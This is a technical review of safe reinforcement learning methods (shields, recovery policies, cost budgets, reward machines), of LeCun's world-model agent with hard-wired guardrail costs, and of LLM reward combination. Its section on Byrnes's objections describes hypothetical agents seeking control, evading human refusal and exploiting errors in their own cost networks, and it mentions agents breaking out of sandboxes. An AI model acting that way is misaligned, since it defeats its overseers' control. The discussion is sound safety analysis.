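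Later methods make the switch between reward and cost less abrupt. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), CRPO tends to oscillate between updates that consider only reward and updates that consider only cost, and a successor called PCRPO reduces this conflict by switching more gradually. CPO also switches abruptly, taking steps that only reduce cost whenever a policy exceeds its limit. *CSPO* (2026) keeps a multiplier but scales each correction by how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters. This damped the oscillations in navigation and walking tasks. More aggressive scaling brought policies back within the limit faster but reduced their reward.

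### Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

Switching between updates affects what a policy learns, but it cannot stop a dangerous action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) puts a selector called a shield between the policy and the environment. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe.

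Engineers have to supply a safety specification and an abstraction. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events. The abstraction is a simplified model that covers everything the environment might do next. An algorithm treats the two as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows, and finds every state from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield permits an action only if every state it could lead to is one of these.

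Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. If the controller opened the valve at 94 litres, another 6 litres could enter before the valve could close. The shield therefore blocks opening above 93 litres, before a sensor could detect an overflow.

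Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves the agent at least one permitted action, because every state in the safe set has an action that keeps the agent in the set. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then force a violation. Both proofs depend on the model. If the tank does something that the model rules out, this counts as a win for the agent in the construction, and the shield permits every action from then on.

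In a driving simulation, a shielded car never hit a wall and learned faster than an unshielded car, which was still hitting walls at the end of training. Shielding also sped up learning in two grid worlds and the water tank. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when a submarine may surface, without changing the score. The shields for the grid worlds, car and tank took 2 seconds or less to compute. But the Seaquest shield read its inputs from the game's internal state, while the agent had only the screen. A physical robot would need sensors accurate enough to replace that internal state.

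A shield that forbids every possible collision would keep the courier at the depot, just as a cost limit of zero does. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses probabilistic shields, which block actions according to an adjustable risk threshold. Its software also generates the environment model automatically from the rules of a simulated grid world, but a real yard has no such rules for the software to use.

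Other filters check each action as it arrives, so engineers do not have to solve the whole game in advance. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes two of them. Model predictive shielding switches to a backup policy unless it can certify that the robot could recover from the proposed action. A predictive safety filter searches for a safe plan that begins with the proposed action.

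### Handing control to a recovery policy

When engineers have no model of the environment, they can train the selector on examples of accidents. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use two policies and a risk critic. The task policy pursues only reward, and the recovery policy tries to reduce the critic's risk estimate. The critic learns to satisfy

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

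where c is 1 if the present state is a violation and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If its estimated risk is above a threshold ε_risk, the recovery policy acts instead.

The discount factor γ_risk limits how early the warning can come. A collision certain to happen in k steps has a risk of γ_risk^k. In one navigation task, γ_risk was 0.8 and ε_risk was 0.3, so a certain collision would trigger the recovery policy if it was five steps away (risk 0.33) but not six (risk 0.26). The settings for a physical robot, 0.55 and 0.05, also give five steps' warning. A machine that needs more than five steps to stop would require different settings.

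The critic needs examples of violations before the task policy starts to learn. Thananjeyan and colleagues produced them deliberately, for example by steering simulated robots into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot had to pull out a block without toppling its neighbours, they collected 20,000 steps, only 363 of which reached a violation. The method still worked well with 1,000 steps but did much worse with none.

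Recovery RL was tested on six simulated tasks, with ten runs each, against an unconstrained agent and five methods that use penalties or multipliers. The score was the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of violations plus one. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. It also scored about three times as high on a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, though this test had only three runs per algorithm and two alternatives.

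The ratio exaggerates differences when violations are rare. An algorithm with 99 successes and no violations scores 100, but a single violation cuts its score to 50. Recovery RL still did well on the separate counts. It was among the safest methods on every simulated task, and its success rate matched or beat the next best on all but the one with a moving obstacle.

Like the per-action thresholds in lexicographic methods, a risk threshold in each state can reduce reward below what an average limit would allow. With a threshold of 0.04, the courier could never take the short route.

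### Switching as the cost budget runs down

A selector that counts past costs can allow a risky action now and forbid the same action later. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed one for agents that learn from recorded data and whose cost limit may change after training. Their method, CAPS, needs no model of the environment, but the data must include both rewards and costs. It trains at least two policies, one to maximise reward and one to minimise cost, with a critic for each objective. At every step it then does the following:

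1. Collect a proposed action from each policy.
2. Discard any action for which the cost so far plus the predicted future cost exceeds the limit. The prediction assumes that the cost-minimising policy takes over after this action.
3. Take the remaining action with the highest predicted reward or, if none remains, the one with the lowest predicted cost.

Suppose the courier robot has a budget of 40 collisions for 1,000 trips. The short route passes the test while any of the budget is left, because the robot could always retreat to the depot afterwards. The robot therefore takes the short route until its fortieth collision, after about 400 trips on average, and stays at the depot for the other 600. It stays within budget on every run, but it earns only 4 per trip, less than the 6 it would earn by always taking the long route. This happens because the test only checks that a safe retreat exists,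 not whether the robot should save some of its budget for later.

Chemingui and colleagues prove that if the cost critic is perfect, the expected total cost over T steps is at most the limit plus Tε. If the limit is unachievable, the lowest achievable cost replaces it in the bound. The term ε is the largest difference that chance can make in one step to the lowest achievable remaining cost. It is zero in a deterministic environment, so the limit holds exactly. For the courier, ε is 1, because any trip may or may not end in a collision. The rule keeps to the limit of 40 collisions in 1,000 trips, but the bound is 1,040, which guarantees nothing.

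In tests on 38 simulated tasks, with results averaged over three cost limits, the better of two CAPS versions met the constraint on 34 tasks, while the next best method met it on 19. At the tightest limits tested, CAPS met the constraint on 18 tasks and the next best method on 11. Two policies were enough for competitive results, and going from four to eight brought little improvement.

### Changing the reward at each stage of a task

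A selector can also change the task term itself. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) does this with a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. A labelling function detects events in the environment, such as picking up a coffee. Each event can move the automaton to a new state, which determines the agent's reward function.

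In one example, a simulated robot has to deliver coffee to an office without stepping on fragile decorations. The reward machine starts in a state that gives no reward. When the robot picks up coffee, the machine moves to a second state, which gives a reward of 1 for reaching the office. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the run with no reward.

The agent's policy receives the machine's state as an extra input, much as Saute RL adds the remaining budget. The machine's structure can speed up learning, because the agent can calculate the reward each action would have earned in every state of the machine. For example, a robot that enters the office without coffee can still learn the route for when it has coffee to deliver.

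To use a reward machine, designers must supply its stages and a reliable event detector, but not a model of how the environment changes. The number of stages must be finite, so the machine cannot keep an unlimited count of collisions, but six stages are enough to end the courier's run at its fifth collision.

In the coffee example, the robot's incentive to avoid breaking decorations depends only on how much reward it would lose by breaking one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot would accept up to a 19 per cent chance of breaking a decoration to save two steps. If it had no way to deliver the coffee, it would have no reward to lose and therefore no incentive to avoid breaking decorations. A separate constraint or shield would avoid this trade-off between safety and reward.

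Training a separate policy for each stage can also make the whole task take longer. In a hierarchical version of the method, each policy tries to finish its own stage as quickly as possible, so the robot goes to the nearest coffee machine even when a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter. The same short-sightedness could affect safety if finishing one stage quickly left a robot in a dangerous position for the next.

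### Missed dangers and false alarms

A learned selector can fail by missing a danger or detecting it too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded which policy was in control when violations happened. In the block task, the recovery policy was already active in at least 95 per cent of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the robot could not escape it. They suggest that a robot in this position could ask a person for help. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not active in any of the violations. The critic never classified the proposed actions as too risky, so asking for help would not have prevented these violations.

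Early in training, a selector may have too few examples to be reliable. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) handles this with a soft selector. A network learns limits on the agent's actions, and the algorithm applies them with a probability equal to the share of labelled examples the limits classify correctly. At 70 per cent accuracy, it would check 70 per cent of actions and let the rest through. This prevents poor limits from controlling all the agent's behaviour, but it is hard to justify on a physical robot, where unchecked actions could cause damage.

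Pham and colleagues also label uncertain examples by running a recovery policy from each uncertain state to see whether it survives for a set number of steps. The action that led to the state counts as safe if the policy survives and unsafe if it repeatedly fails. The method requires an environment that can return to chosen states, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

Even perfect prediction does not guarantee a safe choice, because a selector also needs good alternatives to the actions it rejects. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter for robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. The filter used an exact simulator to look ahead, so its predictions had no model error. It raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across eight combinations of policy and benchmark. In one combination, the share rose from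 40.4 to 63.4 per cent, which still left more than a third of episodes unsafe. Of the 500 episodes in that test, the filter made 122 unsafe ones safe and seven safe ones unsafe.

False alarms can stop an agent from completing its task. Chemingui and colleagues tried a version of CAPS that estimated the future cost of each policy separately, instead of assuming the agent would switch to the safest one. The estimates frequently exceeded the limit, so the selector kept choosing the lowest-cost action and earned little reward. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the filter remained safe without a training term that discourages unnecessary corrections, but task performance fell.

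Learned filters are not always overly cautious. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested one filter with both a strong policy and a deliberately weaker one on a task that involved handling a bag of sweets. The filter let the strong policy work without unnecessary corrections. A strong policy is a useful test because frequent interventions are then likely to be false alarms.

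### Task policies that never learn about danger

If a selector always intervenes in time, the task policy never experiences the consequences of its dangerous choices. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to train a policy when a shield replaces its action. The designer can punish the rejected action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. With the second method, an optimal policy can propose unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Punishment discourages such proposals but is not guaranteed to eliminate them, so the shield has to stay on after training with either method.

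Recovery RL uses the second method. When the recovery policy takes over, the algorithm records the result as if the action the task policy proposed had caused it. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed its task, because it could not connect its proposals with what happened next and could keep proposing the same unsafe actions. With relabelling, it learns that some proposals lead to a detour, but not that they would have led to a collision.

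This matters less if the filter is permanent. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a suitable filter leads to the best safe policy, even if the task policy has no information about the filter. The filter must prevent every violation while restricting the agent as little as possible, and the learning algorithm must converge in ordinary problems. A learned filter may not meet the first condition. If it keeps changing during training, as the one in Recovery RL does, the task policy's environment also changes, which the proof does not cover.

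Experiments support training with the filter in place. In *FAITH* (2026), a policy trained without its filter earned less task reward because it had not adapted to the filter's corrections, and it was also slightly less safe. The learned filter was safer when its training data included runs by the backup policy, which covered situations that the task policy seldom reached. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment for robots that play a competitive game, so that each policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. Both designs make the policy more dependent on its filter.

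*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) shows how strongly a policy can depend on its safety filter. Once the filter was removed, policies trained behind it collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes with the common algorithm SAC and in 8.0 per cent with IQL. The proposed remedy trains the policy to imitate the filter's corrected actions as well as to earn reward. This eliminated collisions in the training setting, with three agents and four obstacles.

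The same policies then faced a crowd of 16 agents without further training. They collided in 2 to 13 per cent of episodes, whereas policies without the remedy collided in every episode. With the filter removed, the balance between safety and task reward again depended on the weights. Giving reward more weight relative to imitation raised the share of agents that reached their goals in the training setting from 93.2 to as much as 97.9 per cent, without collisions, but it led to more collisions in the crowd.

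## How does LeCun's proposed agent combine hard-wired and trainable costs?

Yann LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an agent that adds hard-wired costs to learned ones, then searches for actions that keep the total low. A module called the configurator sets the weight of each cost. The paper describes a direction for research rather than a working system.

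### Planning with a world model

Most of the agents discussed so far learn by trying actions and receiving rewards or costs. LeCun wanted to reduce the number of real trials because they are expensive and can be dangerous. His agent instead learns a world model, which predicts how an action will change the state of the world, and tests plans inside it:

1. The perception module estimates the present state from the sensors.
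2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that those actions would lead to.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the agent adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, repeating steps 3 and 4 until it finds a low-cost plan.
6. The agent carries out the first action or first few actions, observes the result and plans again.

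Control engineers call this model-predictive control. Unlike in the classical version, LeCun's agent learns the world model and part of the cost. He also wants every module to be differentiable, so that the agent can calculate how a small change in any action would change the total cost.

Planning is slow, and the agent has only one world model, so it can plan only one complex task at a time. For familiar tasks, it uses a reactive policy that maps the state directly to an action. The agent trains this policy to imitate actions its planner chose earlier. The policy uses neither the world model nor the cost module, so the hard-wired costs influence it only through the plans it was trained on. If the policy fails to imitate a safe plan correctly in a new situation, the agent does not check the resulting action against those costs in this mode.

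### Intrinsic cost and the critic

The cost module gives each state s a single number, which LeCun calls its energy and compares to discomfort:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

The intrinsic cost (IC) is a sum of k hard-wired functions with weights uᵢ. The trainable cost (TC), or critic, is a sum of l learned functions with weights vⱼ. The configurator sets all the weights.

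For a robot, the intrinsic cost could rise with excessive force on its body, dangerous heat or a low battery. It could also rise when the robot wields a dangerous tool or perceives a person in pain, and fall when the robot stands up, encounters something new or receives praise. LeCun's hard-wired costs therefore include task terms as well as safety terms, and many of the safety terms protect the robot itself. He insists that the intrinsic cost be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

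The critic's main job is to predict future intrinsic cost. The agent stores each state in memory with its time and intrinsic cost. To train the critic, it retrieves a past state s_τ and the intrinsic cost recorded δ steps later, then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error

(IC(s_τ₊δ) − TC(s_τ))²

Suppose the courier robot has an intrinsic cost of 1 for a collision, and the critic predicts that cost from the gate of the crowded yard. One trip in ten through the yard ends in a collision, so the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.10. The planner can then use this estimate at the gate, even if the collision would happen further ahead than the world model can predict.

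The memory can also contain states that the world model only simulated. This would let the critic learn about accidents the robot has never had, which is valuable when real accidents are rare. But it would also pass the world model's errors on to the critic.

In the simplest version of this scheme, the planner can count the same collision twice, once when the world model predicts it and once in the critic's forecast for an earlier state. The planner can avoid this by adding the forecast only at the last predicted state, to cover what happens after the plan ends.

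The critic also represents subgoals. The configurator can direct it towards an intermediate target, such as reaching a doorway on the way to a delivery. LeCun suggests that an agent could also watch experts, infer the objective they seem to be pursuing, and make it part of the critic. In these cases the critic is a learned task term, so a low trainable cost does not necessarily mean that the agent expects little discomfort or danger.

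### The configurator's weights

The functions IC₁ to ICₖ are immutable, but the configurator can still change how much weight each one gets. Suppose the intrinsic cost measures expected harm and the trainable cost measures distance from a subgoal. Plan A has an intrinsic cost of 0.8 and a trainable cost of 1, while plan B has an intrinsic cost of 0.1 and a trainable cost of 3. The agent chooses plan A because its total cost is lower, at 1.8 compared with 3.1.

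| Intrinsic weight u | Trainable weight v | Total for plan A | Total for plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | A |
| 5 | 1 | 5.0 | 3.5 | B |
| 5 | 2 | 6.0 | 6.5 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | A |

The agent chooses Plan B only if u is more than about 2.86 times v. Raising v from 1 to 2 therefore makes the agent choose the more harmful plan again, even though the intrinsic cost and its weight haven't changed.

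The configurator needs some of this freedom, because a robot that is about to run out of power may have to give its battery more weight than its curiosity. But a configurator that can reweight every drive can also make an agent ignore danger to pursue a subgoal. To guarantee that a hard-wired safety cost influences the agent, designers would have to fix its weight too and bound the weighted trainable costs, much as Nayebi bounds the task reward.

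Errors in the critic can have the same effect as a bad weight. With u = 5 and v = 1, plan B's total cost is 1.5 lower than plan A's. If the critic overestimated plan B's trainable cost by 1.6, the agent would choose plan A.

### Guardrail objectives

LeCun later separated the objectives by purpose in two talks, *Objective-Driven AI* (2023) at MIT and *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) at Harvard. A task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, while separate guardrail objectives are "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The guardrail costs apply to every state in the predicted sequence, so the planner has to account for dangers along the way as well as at the end. The task cost in his diagrams applies to the final state.

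The agent can also plan at several levels of detail. In LeCun's example of a trip from New York University to Paris, the top level plans how to reduce the distance to Paris and predicts that the traveller will first be at the airport. The level below breaks getting to the airport down into going to the street and finding a taxi. Guardrails apply at every level, but they would need to differ between levels because a prediction as coarse as "at the airport" doesn't include details such as a pedestrian in front of the taxi.

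In 2023, LeCun applied the same idea to chatbots. The system would plan an abstract representation of its answer, using guardrail costs for factuality, toxicity and style. A language model would then turn that representation into words. He argued that this would remove the need for fine-tuning with human feedback. But these guardrails would probably be frozen classifiers, like the harm classifiers described earlier. They would also score only the planned representation, so a mistake by the language model could still produce a harmful sentence.

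In his 2023 talk, LeCun said that guardrails can make AI systems safe, and in 2024 he made the stronger claim that they can make them "safe by construction". But in both talks, the planner he describes minimises the guardrail costs together with the task cost, so a large enough task benefit can still outweigh a guardrail.

Guardrails also depend on the world model's predictions, since even a perfect collision cost cannot reject a plan if the model fails to predict the collision. LeCun lists planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem, in particular how to prevent bad plans in parts of the space where the model is uncertain. He also lists learning the cost modules as unsolved.

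### Byrnes's objections

AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes examined the 2022 proposal in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He accepts that the design could lead to controllable AI, but only if someone works out what code to put in the intrinsic cost module. He thinks the suggestions in LeCun's paper would more likely produce an agent that resists control.

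Some of the proposed drives would give a capable planner reasons to seek control. An agent with a cost for a low battery would benefit from ensuring that people could not refuse to recharge it. An agent with a cost for pain would benefit from preventing people from hurting it, and a curious agent would benefit from being able to explore without permission. Alignment researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that control and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal. Byrnes cites Stuart Russell's example of an agent that must survive to fetch coffee.

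Byrnes thinks that removing the three drives would not solve the problem. Curiosity may be essential for the agent to learn, and an ordinary goal such as designing a better solar cell creates similar incentives. He also rejects the comparison with people, who can be good colleagues despite having the same drives, because most people also have drives to be kind and follow norms. An AI would have those drives only if its designers built them in.

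The argument gives a reason to expect this tendency but not an estimate of its strength. An agent would show it only if it could predict people's reactions and plan far enough ahead to benefit from changing them. A cost for evading human control could also outweigh the value of a full battery if it were weighted heavily enough. But that requires a cost function that reliably detects evasion, and Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write one.

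Byrnes next objects to LeCun's treatment of the social drives, which is limited to a few phrases about finding human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. He tries to turn those phrases into a design in which people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether a nearby person is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers then train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze the network and add it to the intrinsic cost.

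This network could give an excellent score to a terrible situation. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people to beds and gives them a constant supply of opioids, so that they feel happy and keep praising it. The AI would have human company, joy and praise, and nobody would be in pain. Byrnes thinks something like this is fairly likely, though he does not claim that a high score proves the agent would pursue it.

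A planner would also search for such errors, even if no designer had imagined them. Byrnes describes two places where it could find them:

- **The frozen cost.** An agent might discover that films of happy people produce good scores, and then edit the films until strange textures produce even better ones. It would have found inputs that fool a network inside its own cost module.
- **The critic.** A capable agent can consider plans unlike anything in its past. If the critic wrongly predicts a very low intrinsic cost for one of them, the search will favour that plan because of the error.

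A more accurate critic would not remove the frozen cost's errors, since even a perfect critic would be predicting a flawed score. Byrnes sees some promise in adding a penalty for unfamiliar plans, but the obvious versions would also stop the agent from learning new things or doing research.

His objection to searching for errors is the strongest of the three because it needs no assumptions about drives or human values. Engineers who build planners for small robots face the same problem. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), Younger warns that optimisers seek out inputs for which a learned model has "hallucinated large returns or complete safety".

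### Replies to Byrnes

One commenter pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost would take as input the state representation that the perception module and world model produce, rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the frozen network handle unfamiliar situations, but expected the representations to be much harder for people to label than video.

He also asked how an immutable cost could work if the representation keeps changing. Suppose the courier's perception module uses one internal number to represent the distance to the nearest person, and the collision cost is computed from that number. If further training changes what the number represents, the cost function will stay the same but will no longer measure the risk of a collision.

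Another commenter suggested making the other modules learn more slowly. The world model's most abstract levels could change only between versions of the agent, perhaps very little in any five-year period, so that the agent's costs, monitoring tools and human overseers could keep up. Separate networks could also translate the world model's internal states into text that people can check. Slower learning would reduce the mismatch between a frozen cost and its inputs, but would also remove some of the adaptability that makes a world model attractive.

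Others proposed training the cost on much more data about human feelings, for example by starting with a network that predicts video. Byrnes considered this normal good practice but thought it left the difficult part unsolved. When a commenter asked whether human drives are too complex to write down, he guessed that they might take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but said the problem is that nobody knows what those lines are.

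Byrnes also disagrees with LeCun about the order of research. He compares LeCun's paper to a plan for creating a new intelligent species with almost no discussion of whether it would care about people, even though a vision paper can leave many details for later. He argues that researchers should solve that problem before continuing the rest of the programme, because otherwise they might learn how to build a powerful agent before they know how to make it safe.

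### LeCun's view of safety as engineering

In both versions of *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun proposed that designers align AI as they build it, through trial and error and tests in sandboxes, which are isolated environments where a system's mistakes can do little harm. He compared designing objectives to making laws, which already set objectives for people and for "superhuman entities". He also argued that intelligence is not correlated with a desire to dominate, even in humans.

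That last argument does not rebut Byrnes, whose agent has no desire to dominate and seeks control because it helps keep its battery charged. The comparison with laws is more helpful, but legislators amend laws when people find loopholes, whereas LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be closed to learning and outside modification. If engineers found a loophole in a deployed agent, they would presumably have to replace the agent with a new version.

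LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now runs AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). AMI Labs aims to build systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are "controllable and safe". In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun said that people will still be the boss of AI research assistants that solve problems better than people do, because people will choose what the assistants work on.

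His view did not change after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents are "totally preventable" and result from poor oversight and system design. He said the agents did exactly what people had asked, but their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

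At an event in Seoul that October, LeCun said better system architecture and safety engineering can control these risks, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reported that he also said developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft, and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers.

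Better sandboxes might well have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But the incident also weakens the case for relying on trial and error, because LeCun's method needs sandboxes that work, and he says a leading company's did not. If the agents did what people had asked, the request was also flawed. Byrnes says that writing a request a capable agent can follow safely is still an unsolved problem.

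### Safe planning in learned world models

Two studies from 2026 test a smaller part of the proposal, whether a planner can use a learned world model and still meet a separate safety requirement. Both use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the type of world model that LeCun recommends. A JEPA predicts an abstract representation of the next state without reproducing every pixel of the next image.

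In *JEPA-Shield* (2026), Kim, Yuceel and colleagues plan parking manoeuvres for a simulated car and a tractor with a trailer. They freeze a world model that LeCun helped to develop, then train two more networks. One converts the model's predictions into vehicle movements, and the other marks unsafe areas in the current camera image. Hand-written rules forbid colliding, jackknifing and leaving the workspace.

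The planner allows for errors in the predicted movements. Kim and colleagues compare predictions with 1,000 recorded trajectories kept out of training. They record the largest error on each, scaled to make different distances and angles comparable, and use the 951st smallest to set a margin around future predictions. If new trajectories resemble the recorded ones, the true movement should stay within the margin at least 95 per cent of the time.

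For each action in the plan, a shield then checks whether the vehicle could take the actions up to that point and brake to a stop without breaking a rule anywhere within the margin. At the first action that fails, the shield keeps the last sequence that passed, including its braking manoeuvre.

They tested each method on 96 parking problems in each of three settings.

| Method | Car: parked / unsafe | Tractor-trailer: parked / unsafe | Car in realistic images: parked / unsafe |
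|---|---|---|---|
| World model with a safety penalty | 29.2% / 36.5% | 35.4% / 41.7% | 57.3% / 12.5% |
| Full method with shield and error margin | 84.4% / 0% | 82.3% / 0% | 99.0% / 0% |

The penalty version resembles a guardrail cost in a weighted sum. It predicts the distance to the nearest obstacle and adds a large cost when that distance is negative. Its poor results are evidence against relying on such a penalty, but the two methods also measure danger differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using a constraint. Removing only the shield from the full method is a cleaner test. On the tractor-trailer task, this raised the share of unsafe runs from zero to 34.4 per cent and reduced the parking success rate from 82.3 to 60.4 per cent.

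The full method had no violations in 288 runs, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 1 per cent. The formal guarantee covers errors in predicted movement but not missed obstacles. It also assumes that the vehicle completes a plan without replanning, although in the tests the vehicle replanned after every 0.2 seconds of driving.

It also assumes that the chosen plan resembles the recorded trajectories, which came from experts and existing controllers. The planner, however, picks the best of many candidates according to its own model. If the search tends to select plans whose costs the model underestimates, the errors for those plans could be larger than the recorded ones. Byrnes described this problem in the critic, and a margin based on ordinary driving does not rule it out.

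Younger makes safety a constraint inside the search itself. A network learns to estimate the distance from a simulated robot to the nearest hazard, and subtracting a safety buffer gives a value h. Every step of the plan must satisfy

h(next state) ≥ 0.95 · h(present state)

so the robot can use up at most 5 per cent of its remaining distance from the buffer in one step. The planner replaces the curved functions of the world model with straight-line approximations near its current plan, solves the simpler problem, and repeats this up to 40 times. It starts from a plan found by random sampling.

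Younger compared the new planner with two that rely on sampling alone, which drew 128 times as many samples so that all three took equally long. In the main comparison, over 240 episodes on two navigation tasks, the new planner broke a safety rule in 21 per cent of episodes and each of the others in 25 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without the sampled starting plan, the new planner's violations rose to 58 per cent, so including a constraint in the search does not make a planner safe if the search starts from a bad plan.

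The learned distance estimate worked better as a warning. For each planner, 93 to 98 per cent of violations followed a plan that had already failed the safety test in the model. The robot carried on because it had no fallback when the planner could not find a safe plan. A braking manoeuvre like the one in JEPA-Shield might have prevented some of these violations.

On the task with more obstacles, raising the buffer from zero to 0.1 or 0.2 metres reduced violations from 37 to 13 per cent, but raising it to 0.5 metres increased them to 43 per cent. At that distance the planner often found no plan that met the constraint.

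| Part of LeCun's proposal | Kim and colleagues | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Learned from camera images, then frozen | Learned from recorded sensor readings |
| Safety term | Hand-written rules applied to a learned map of unsafe areas | Learned distance to the nearest hazard |
| Effect on planning | Shield rejects unsafe plans | Constraint on every step |
| Critic | None | Predicts task reward after the plan ends |
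| Configurator | None | None |
| Social drives | None | None |

Both studies support LeCun's idea of checking predicted states against a separate safety term, although a shield produced better results than adding a guardrail cost to the task cost. Neither study tests whether a configurator would keep the safety weight high enough. They also provide little evidence about control-seeking, since Kim and colleagues' planner looks at most 6.4 seconds ahead and neither robot has to predict how people would respond to its plans.

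## How are safety and helpfulness rewards combined when training language models?

Developers usually turn a language model into a chatbot in three stages. They first fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then train a reward model on human comparisons of answers, with the same formula that Christiano and colleagues applied to video clips. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. If x is a prompt, y is an answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score, this last stage maximises

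E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before reinforcement learning, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which CPO also uses. The coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to π_ref, where the reward model is most reliable.

The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the reward model scores only the finished answer. Dai and colleagues, for example, assign both the reward and the cost to the last token and zero to every earlier one. The whole answer therefore works like a single action, and an expected-cost limit caps the average cost per answer across all prompts.

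Helpfulness and safety conflict when a user asks for something dangerous, so many developers score them separately. Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars, and two scoring models rate four answers from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation with some usable details | 1 | 0.6 |
| Broad overview | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 |

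Developers have combined such scores in at least five ways. In the next table, the cost of an answer is 1 − s, the average cost is c̄, and the cost limit is 0.1. The example leaves out the KL penalty.

| Design | What training maximises | What people set | Best choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | s if the prompt has a safety tag or s is below 0.15, otherwise h | Tags and threshold | Without a tag, the detailed explanation; with a tag, the overview or the refusal |
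| Sum | h + ws | Rules that define s | Overview, if w is above 1.25 |
| Constraint | Average h, subject to c̄ ≤ 0.1 | Cost limit | Detailed explanation a quarter of the time, otherwise the overview |
| Fixed penalty | Average h − λ · max(0, c̄ − 0.1) | Cost limit and λ | The same mixture, if λ is above 1.25 |
| Product | h × s | Written safety policy | Detailed explanation |

In all five designs, the safety score comes from a trained model that developers freeze for at least a round of training.

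### A gate between two reward models

When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, it used separate reward models for helpfulness, R_h, and safety, R_s, because a single model can struggle to judge both. A fixed rule chose which score counted for each answer:

- R_s, if the prompt had a safety tag or R_s was below 0.15
- R_h, in all other cases

Meta then rescaled the chosen score and subtracted the KL penalty.

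On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 per cent of the unsafe answers. If a prompt had no tag, an unsafe answer that scored above the threshold would receive its full helpfulness score. The gate therefore relied heavily on people tagging the right prompts in advance.

Under this rule, safety above the threshold also adds nothing to the score. The detailed explanation in the example scores 1 without a tag, while the overview scores only 0.5. A tag removes helpfulness from the score, so a bare refusal scores as well as the overview. Meta may have reduced this effect by including 10 per cent helpfulness data in the safety model's training, which made the model better at choosing between two safe answers.

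The gate can also reward an unsafe answer more than a safe one, because it switches between safety and helpfulness scores as if they were in the same units. Without a tag, an answer with a safety score of 0.12 receives a reward of 0.12, while a perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.1 receives 0.1.

Meta updated both the safety and helpfulness reward models throughout the project, using more than 1.4 million comparisons collected in weekly batches to keep them accurate as the chatbot's answers changed.

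### Adding scores for written rules

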